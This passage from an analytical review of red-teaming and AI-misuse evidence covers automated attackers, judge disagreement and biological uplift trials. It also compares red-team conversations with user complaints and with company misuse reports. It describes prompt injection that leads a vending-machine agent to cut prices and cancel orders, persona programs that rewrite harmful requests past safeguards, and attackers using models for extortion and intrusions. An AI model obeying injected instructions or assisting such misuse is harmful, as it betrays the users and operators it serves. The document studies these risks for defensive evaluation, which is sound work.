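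This estimate assumes that people respond to instructions roughly as a language model does, and nobody has tested that. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are a reason to run experiments with people, not a replacement for them. People might ignore a definition that changes what a model does. They also respond to money. Piece-rate pay led Anthropic's crowdworkers to reuse templates, and the simulated attackers had no such incentive.

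The same attacks and responses can yield different success rates depending on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated evaluators identical responses from two Llama models. For one model, one evaluator counted 1.9% of 520 attacks as successful, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. The two evaluators also differed on which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

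Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and some came from different ideas of harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts as misinformation. The human labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. Two published success rates can therefore differ fourfold even when the attackers do not differ. Before comparing two red teams, a developer should at least have the same judge score both, without knowing which team produced which conversation.

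### Automated attackers against people

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model it had trained to attack other models. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learned by playing against a varied group of defending models, which were learning to resist it at the same time. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models. The training focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else.

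To compare models with people as attackers, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They replaced the human entrants' attacks with ones written by models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without trying it out, and did better when it could test its ideas on the defender first. GPT-Red, which could also test its ideas, had the highest success rate and substantially outperformed the human entrants.

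Part of that lead comes from access. GPT-5.5 matched the humans without practising on the defender and beat them when it could practise, with no change to the model. The researchers also reused attacks that people had written during a contest, so they could not give humans and models equal time, feedback or numbers of attempts. An automated attacker with plenty of access found more successful attacks than the contest had produced, but the comparison doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against a skilled person with the same access and a month to work.

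The next test suggests why a stronger attacker is useful anyway. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human attacks on the newer GPT-5.6, all of them failed, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. A developer who tested only with the stored human attacks would have thought the problem was solved.

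Stored attacks are a poor substitute for the people who wrote them, who would have changed their approach after the first one failed. GPT-5.6 was also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may resist GPT-Red better than it resists an equally capable attacker with different methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

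OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside the contest, against an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The researchers had chosen those goals. In terms of Chouldechova and colleagues' probabilistic threat model, an automated attacker can supply skill and persistence, but somebody still has to decide what goals attackers have and how often they have them.

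### Giving automated attackers an identity

One response is to give an automated attacker a persona. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added short descriptions of imaginary people to an existing program that rewrites harmful requests to get them past a model's defences. Two were "experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test on six models.

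| Persona | Success on one model (2025) | Average success on six models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 26% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% |

The expert personas helped in both tests. The small gain from the ordinary users disappeared when the researchers added more models. When a program invented personas to suit each request, the invented users produced the most varied prompts of any condition but raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. The follow-up suggests that demographic details mainly add variety, while a stated motive and matching skills make attacks more successful. This is only a plausible guess, because there were just four hand-written personas and they differed in many ways at once.

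Neither test shows that the personas represent real people. A language model playing a yoga instructor still has a language model's knowledge and skill. The researchers did not compare its prompts with those of real yoga instructors, and they warn that personas can be fairly stereotypical and fall far short of people's actual expertise and experience. If a developer used a hundred personas and claimed to have tested its model with a hundred kinds of people, that claim would make the overlap problem harder to see.

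The follow-up also let 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI systems write their own personas. Ten wrote about themselves at least once, usually mentioning hobbies and background, whereas they gave their invented characters skills and aims. Some held back when the persona was based on themselves, and one said that writing "I" had "felt too close". This reluctance is another way well-meaning testers differ from attackers. Asking testers to write a character who would attack the model, rather than to attack it themselves, may reduce the reluctance, but the study was too small to measure by how much.

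### When the tester's identity still matters

A strong automated attacker makes it less important for human testers to resemble real attackers if anyone can easily verify that an attack succeeded and one capable attacker is enough to cause the harm. Leaking a customer's private data is an example, since whether the data left the system doesn't depend on who wrote the attack. A developer looking for such a flaw has little reason to prefer a tester who resembles the average thief to one who is much better at stealing. A stronger attacker's failure is also more reassuring, though it doesn't prove the system is safe.

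This advantage does not help in estimating how often real attacks will succeed, because an automated attacker that can run indefinitely and practise on the target will succeed far more often than most criminals. Wallace and colleagues note that their test gives higher success rates than real attacks would have, because it leaves out protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

A red-teamer's identity matters most when the harm depends on how the people concerned understand the output. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who were targets of the stigma attached to universities outside the capital. The participants were paid the equivalent of $38 for 45-minute sessions, in which they made 82 attempts to draw out prejudiced answers. Of these attempts, 52 were counted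 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The participants reported high effort and some frustration, which an automated attacker would not experience.

The reported results include no comparison group of outsiders, so they can't show that the participants found insults other people would have missed. The case for involving the participants is that a remark about a provincial university may sound harmless to somebody who has never had to explain where they studied. GPT-Red could probably generate thousands of such remarks in the time it took the participants to make 82 attempts, but somebody would still have to decide which ones were insulting. People who have lived with the stereotype are much harder to replace as judges than as prompt writers.

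## Trials that use novices in place of malicious actors

A red-teamer who gets dangerous instructions out of a model has shown that the model can produce them. The instructions may still be useless to somebody who cannot follow them, or no better than what a search engine would find. To learn how much a model would really help a malicious person, researchers run uplift trials. They randomly give some participants an AI model plus the internet and the others the internet alone, then set everyone the same task. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the success rate with the model and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it,

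uplift = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Some trials report the ratio *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub> instead, which can look dramatic when both rates are tiny.

Most trials recruit novices, such as students with little laboratory experience, and developers treat the results as evidence about malicious people who know equally little. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups, apart from chance, to the model, but it doesn't make the participants more like terrorists. Most of the published trials concern biological weapons, and their participants do harmless laboratory work or write a plan instead of making a weapon.

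### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

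Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks. Seventy-seven of them could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

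The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. Active Site gives the success rates for each task in its own summary:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
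| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). Participants with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

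The models may have helped people get further without helping them finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so an early lead can carry over to later steps. Under a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

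Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is imprecise. By a standard calculation, it is compatible with models lowering the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raising it by as much as 7. That range excludes the 15-point gain forecast by a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), who expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

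### Larger gains at the computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much bigger effect on work that needs no laboratory. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, were each given either models or only the internet for longer programming tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

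Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

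Models made no detectable difference on one test, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everybody the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the need to search for information, which is where a model would have been most useful. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If sharing the paper explains the result, a trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group can already find.

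The two results seem to show that models help more with knowledge than with laboratory skill, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests. Participants in the Active Site trial would probably agree, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and handling cells may be easier to learn by watching. But the trials also differed in their participants and in how many steps in a row had to succeed, so the gap between their results does not measure only the difference between knowledge and skill.

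A smaller laboratory trial was more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a standard task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a final chemical test confirmed the product for three and two of them respectively. Staff had also helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot and consider their observations of how people used the model as important as the scores. For instance, volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly received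 instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

### Plans written in character

In most trials, participants only write a plan, which experts then grade. In the largest, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants received a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker's life history, radicalisation and motives, and wrote their plans in the first person. Some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it in a second session.

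Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights counted uplift as material only if a score rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of its range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that a retest no longer found material uplift. Yet graders judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, and all four types passed the threshold for that measure. A red team that looked only at the model's answers would have flagged all four.

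The profiles gave everyone the same goal, which makes the plans easier to compare. But they can't give a student a murderer's motives, just as a persona doesn't give an automated attacker new skills. Outside the nuclear group, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one relevant university-level course but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the subject. They argue that people with less training could not act on a model's advice and that people with more could already plan an attack without help.

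The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared plans by novices who had five hours with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. The developer states that the study was not statistically significant and had a significant outlier, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift. Comparing two models can suggest which one helps more, but it cannot show that neither helps more than the internet.

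### Do experts gain more?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is the study most often cited for the claim that experts gain more than novices from access to a model. OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and to 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Access raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests.

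The experts' gain was three and a half times as large, but for security reasons OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model. The students were also older and better educated than intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

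In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested teams instead of individuals. Twelve teams of three spent seven weeks planning a biological attack, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Most teams included someone with biology experience. Plans from the eight teams with a language model averaged 3.30 on a nine-point scale, and plans from the four teams without one averaged 3.52 (P = 0.64).

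Three additional teams, all with access to a model, had different skills. Two with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 teams. The third was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the highest. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. The top score is a little generous, because fewer experts judged that plan and it skipped a discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. That team did well mainly by reading scientific papers carefully, not by using its AI skills. RAND had no internet-only versions of the three extra teams, so it could compare their scores but could not measure how uplift varied with expertise.

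In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected to the announcement that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. RAND had tested only the ability to write a plan. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and one refused so many requests that its users went back to Google.

Later models have done better in Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, which show that experts can gain from a good model. In 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference, although graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

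It is much less certain whether experts gain more than novices. In an earlier Anthropic trial with novices, included in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of past studies, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53. That is more than the experts' 1.97, but the models and tasks differed and the earlier trial had only 8 to 10 people per group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. No trial described here has tested this properly by giving novices, people with some training and experts the same model and task.

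### Which way the stand-ins bias the answer

Uplift is a treatment effect, so a difference between participants and malicious actors distorts it only if that difference changes how much the model helps. Differences in prior skill usually will. Suppose a model multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.5. A novice with a 6% chance of succeeding alone rises to about 9%, a half-trained attacker with a 40% chance rises to 50%, and an expert with a 95% chance rises to about 97%. A trial with novices would then badly understate the benefit to the half-trained attacker and slightly overstate the benefit to the expert. Real models may not help everyone by the same factor, but when success rates are very low, any gain in percentage points is likely to be small.

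Participants also lack an attacker's motive. Most earn the same whether they succeed or fail, and one of RAND's teams used the first page of its plan to dispute its assigned scenario. That team had no model, so its protest may have made the models look slightly better. More determined people would probably succeed more often with or without a model. Uplift might increase if those with a model checked its answers for mistakes and kept asking until they got a useful one, or decrease if those without a model eventually found the same information elsewhere. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it could attract people who are mainly interested in the money.

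It is also unclear how extra time would change the results. OpenAI's participants had five hours, and all but two of the 100 finished, so the limit rarely stopped them. But they spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task, whereas an attacker could keep checking for months. In the Active Site trial, more weeks might have let the people with models turn their lead on the early steps into finished work. But at Los Alamos, a second attempt let the group without a model partly catch up.

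Novices' lack of practice with AI more clearly makes trials underestimate what a skilled user could do. Despite their training, 40% of Active Site's participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On one test, the best model scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Someone who had learned when to trust the model could have closed much of that gap. But many real attackers may use AI no better than students do, so this criticism applies more to a trial meant to find the worst case than to one meant to describe a typical attacker.

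Differences in money and materials, by contrast, mostly make the trial overstate the added risk from models. Active Site supplied the laboratory and its contents, whereas an attacker has to obtain equipment and ingredients without attracting attention. If most attackers would fail at that stage, even a large uplift in the laboratory would lead to few additional attacks. However, the trial would understate the risk if models also helped with the stages it left out. Money can also buy expertise, so a model may make less difference to a rich organisation than to a person with no one to ask.

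Working in a team has a similar effect. A group that already includes a biologist needs less biological advice, but a biologist and a skilled AI user working together may get more out of a model than either would alone. RAND tried to form teams with this mix and found no benefit from the models of 2023. Active Site's participants worked alone and could not email anybody or post questions on forums. The ban on asking for help is realistic for attackers who would not dare ask anybody, but it exaggerates the uplift for those who would otherwise ask a friendly expert, because it makes the comparison group too weak.

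An attacker's fear of being caught could make a model either more or less useful to them. A chatbot may seem safer than a professor who might call the police, but the company that runs it may keep records and report suspicious users, so a cautious attacker might avoid it. Trial participants have permission to ask dangerous questions and risk nothing by doing so. Researchers also select participants for trustworthiness. Everyone in OpenAI's study had to pass a criminal background check, which was a sensible precaution but excluded some of the people most like real attackers.

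The net effect of these biases is unknown. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote in a 2026 post for the AI evaluation group METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects. Righetti considers underestimation an important possibility because a trial measures the model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and both that skill and the tools built around a model can take months to develop. Several people still lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the trial's result. That result reflects only one point in time, because four new frontier models came out during the trial and models have improved a great deal since then.

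### The case for studying experts, and for studying novices

Critics of novice trials argue that they reveal the danger too late. A person with partial expertise may need a model only to get past one or two obstacles, while a novice needs help with nearly everything. If so, models will become dangerous in the hands of trained people before novices succeed in the trials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some reason to worry about trained attackers. It had members with graduate degrees in science, and its attempts at biological attacks failed, according to Mouton and colleagues, because it did not understand the bacterium it was using. A good model might have corrected that kind of mistake.

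The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. For each group of people,

expected extra attacks = number of would-be attackers × uplift.

Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a doctorate in biology, and one person in a million in either group wants to commit mass murder. That makes about 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. Because the first group is 1,500 times as large, a model that raised its chance of success by 0.02 percentage points would lead to as many extra attacks as one that raised the experts' chance by 30 points. A trial with 153 people, or even 15,000, could not reliably detect a rise of 0.02 points.

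The calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to be malicious and that all attacks do equal harm. But an expert's attack might kill far more people, which would make the larger number of novices matter less. The calculation also counts everyone without a doctorate as a novice, including laboratory technicians and people with biology degrees. These people far outnumber experts and are far more capable than the typical participant in a novice trial, so they may be the most important group to study.

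Gupta and colleagues defend novice trials for a different reason. Most companies' safety policies are concerned with whether a model would newly enable someone who could not otherwise pose a serious threat, and an expert's results don't show that. This is a reasonable argument for using novices to judge whether a model crosses such a threshold. But it doesn't make expert uplift unimportant, and the idea that trained people can already do everything without help is hard to reconcile with the gains Anthropic's biologists made.

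Trials with experts are difficult to run. Righetti notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also vary much more than novices, so two small groups may be unequal before the trial starts. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design with their ten non-scientists. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

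## What real attackers do, and whether red teams anticipate it

Crowd exercises, contests and novice trials all depend on a guess about what real attackers want and how they work. Records of how people use released models provide a partial check on that guess. AI companies have two such records: conversations that users flagged as unsatisfactory and accounts that the companies banned for misuse. Neither is a random sample of users or attackers, but they leave out different people.

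### Red-team conversations beside users' complaints

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared conversations from three red teams with conversations that users had flagged. They ran one of the red teams themselves to test a way of spreading testers' efforts more evenly. For each conversation, a program generated instructions that named a rule for the model to break, a level of aggression and a situation to act out, such as looking for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target. The red-teamer chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people in the US followed these instructions in 8,360 conversations with a commercial model, averaging about 16 turns each.

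The comparison used 3,976 of these conversations, similar numbers from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON contest, and 3,165 conversations from 2023 that users of a commercial model had flagged. A program turned every conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, placed similar conversations close together on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters. Reviewers then gave each cluster a name. Six of the 20 show how far the four sets differed:

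| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON entrants | STAR red-teamers | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% | 11.0% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
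| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of the 3,767 crowdworker red-team conversations but only 13 of the 3,165 flagged ones. Advice and recommendations accounted for 20 red-team conversations and 954 flagged ones. Nearly half of the flagged conversations fell into three clusters (advice, software and images, and cases where the model could not respond) that held less than 1% of the red-team conversations.

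The flagged conversations are almost no evidence of how often real people ask a model for malicious help, because a flag records a user's complaint, and a fraudster who gets a convincing fake invoice has nothing to complain about. They are better evidence of whether red teams find failures in ordinary use, which Weidinger and colleagues count as one purpose of red-teaming. All three red teams missed most of the problems that users flagged.

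The red teams also differed a great deal from one another. The overlap between two sets is the sum of the smaller of their two shares in each cluster, which ranges from 0% if they have no topic in common to 100% if their mix of topics is identical. By this measure, the flagged conversations overlap by 30% with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, 31% with STAR's and 45% with DEF CON's, while the three red teams overlap by only 34% to 41% with each other. The DEF CON entrants' topics were closer to users' complaints than to those of either other red team.

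Much of this comes from how each exercise was set up. STAR's red-teamers talked about gender and race because their instructions told them to. They could not upload files, so they had little chance of finding the failures users met when asking about images. The four sets also involved different models, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in writing style may have influenced the map.

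STAR argues that vague instructions do not guarantee broad coverage. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON entrants had more freedom than STAR's red-teamers, yet they crowded into a few topics. STAR's random instructions also let researchers compare groups of victims systematically. The model's tendency to produce hate speech and stereotypes depended on particular combinations of race and gender, and adding up the separate effects of each did not predict it.

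### Attackers and judges from the targeted group

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether red-teamers should belong to the group they are asked to target. They expected members to know common stereotypes better, and so to imitate malicious users more closely. Members made half of the attacks on each group, and outsiders made the rest. Members got the model to break the rule they were aiming at in 26% of attempts, and outsiders in 29%. Members got it to break any rule in 41% of attempts, and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

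The test measured how often attacks succeeded, not how closely they resembled real ones. Most people who spread hatred of a group presumably don't belong to it, so outsiders may be the more realistic attackers.

The choice of judges had a clearer effect. In the paper's results table, annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders (P = 0.01). The paper's text gives the outsiders' rate as 30%, but this is probably a slip, since an appendix gives 38%. The 39% is also inconsistent with the table's other figures, which put the outsiders' rate at 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, because a combined rate should not be lower than both. The real gap is probably four to six percentage points.

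Most of the gap came from hate speech, where members reported violations in 50% of conversations and outsiders in 41%. The difference for stereotypes was small and not significant. Members objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to excuse an answer with a disclaimer.

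Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Some disagreements were about the instructions, such as whether a story about prejudice "promotes" it. Others arose because some annotators blamed the attacker for tricking the model. STAR's results therefore support the argument made about the Korean study of university stigma, that members of a targeted group matter more as judges than as attackers.

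### What investigators report about misuse

Misuse reports give much more direct evidence about the people red-teamers are supposed to represent. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's threat-intelligence group found that government-backed hackers used the company's Gemini model mainly to do familiar work faster. Their attempts to bypass its safeguards were basic and failed. In October 2025, OpenAI likewise reported that attackers were adding AI to old methods rather than gaining new ones.

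Other cases from 2025 involved much heavier use of AI. Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with Claude doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. That month, Google described malware that queries a language model while running.

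Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Some built fake dating apps to defraud users, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop highlighted a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. CyberScoop summarized the findings as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals.

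Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for orchestration, the coordination of many steps and tools, and no longer for technical skill. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If Anthropic is right, a company that chooses red-teamers for their technical skill may be selecting for the wrong ability. A one-hour task in a chat window doesn't test how well someone can run an operation.

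Attackers also use products from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. A Chinese influence operator in one case used more than one AI model. Such an operator might get a translation from one model and a list of targets from another, and each request could look harmless on its own. A red team that tests a single model, one conversation at a time, would have little reason to count either answer as a failure.

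Since September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI, according to its November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's account. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, which search a network for weaknesses with little supervision. The agents work faster than human attackers without such tools, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run.

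None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not to change attackers' basic goals.

Some of these tools began as red-teaming software, so attackers and testers can be running the same program. This makes a red team's choice of techniques more realistic. The attackers pair the tools with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. A company that makes its model harder to misuse may therefore reduce misuse of that model without reducing the number of attacks, because some attackers will switch to other models.

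### What Microsoft's red team expected

Almost two years before the NCSC's warning, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) described what Microsoft's AI red team had learned from more than 80 operations. The team starts with a possible real-world harm and works backwards to how someone might cause it. Its members may imitate a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

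One of the team's lessons was to try simple attacks first. Academic researchers often study attacks that use a model's internal calculations to construct an input. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not allow. Microsoft's testers found that basic techniques often worked as well, and sometimes better. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an automated detector of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). The attackers had relied on simple changes and their knowledge of phishing.

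The team also recommends testing whole products, because the model is only one part of what an attacker faces. In one operation, the team built an automated telephone scammer by connecting a language model to software that recognises and produces speech. This was a proof of concept, and the case study includes no estimate of how many people would fall for the scam. But OpenAI's investigators later described this combination of a model with ordinary tools as typical.

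Microsoft's red team anticipated the techniques in the later reports quite well. That is less impressive than it sounds, because "attackers do the easy thing" has long been good advice in computer security. Academic red-teaming, however, often measures more elaborate attacks. A laboratory that tests only those could see their success rate fall while the simple attacks that criminals prefer continued to work.

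A success rate also leaves out the change at the centre of the NCSC's account, the falling cost of each attempt. For an attacker with a fixed budget,

expected victims = (budget ÷ cost per target) × success rate.

Suppose a criminal has $10,000 and 1% of attacks succeed. If each attack costs $100, the criminal can attack 100 organisations and expect one victim. If the cost falls to $1, the same budget covers 10,000 organisations and the expected number of victims rises to 100, but a red team would still measure a 1% success rate.

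### The attackers who get caught

Misuse reports describe only the attackers someone detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds them: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Attackers that all four miss do not appear in the reports, however many there are.

The attackers a company catches can be very unrepresentative of attackers as a whole. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attackers are careless and 100 are careful. If the company catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, it bans 450 careless attackers and five careful ones. Careful attackers are 10% of the original group, but about 1% of those banned and 17% of the 545 still active. A red team modelled on the banned accounts would mostly imitate careless attackers, whom the company is already better at catching.

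The bias can also reinforce itself. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its automated detectors to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk attackers among them. This is a sensible use of the data, but it means next year's banned accounts will include more people who behave like those attackers, even if attackers as a whole have not changed. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people, since one person can open several accounts and a group can share one.

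The NCSC's evidence is similarly limited, because organisations can only report intrusions they notice. The attacks it describes are noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be built for stealth. The finding that none of the weaknesses was new therefore applies only to detected attacks, and someone with a new technique would have good reason to avoid detection.

Publication adds a second filter. Detection favours careless attackers, but investigators then write about the most interesting ones. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. The report has about 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, but these page counts don't show how often each occurs. Because the two filters have opposing effects, readers can't tell whether the published cases are more or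 less sophisticated than the average attack.

Attackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. This gap in the records probably matters most for the capable, cautious attackers whom red-teamers most need to imitate.

The reports are still strong evidence that certain kinds of attack happen. One confirmed case shows that a criminal can run an extortion campaign with a model's help. The reports are weaker evidence of how much the model contributed. Anthropic tries to judge the uplift in each case by speed, scale and depth, but its investigations have no comparison group.

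### What testers want and what they know

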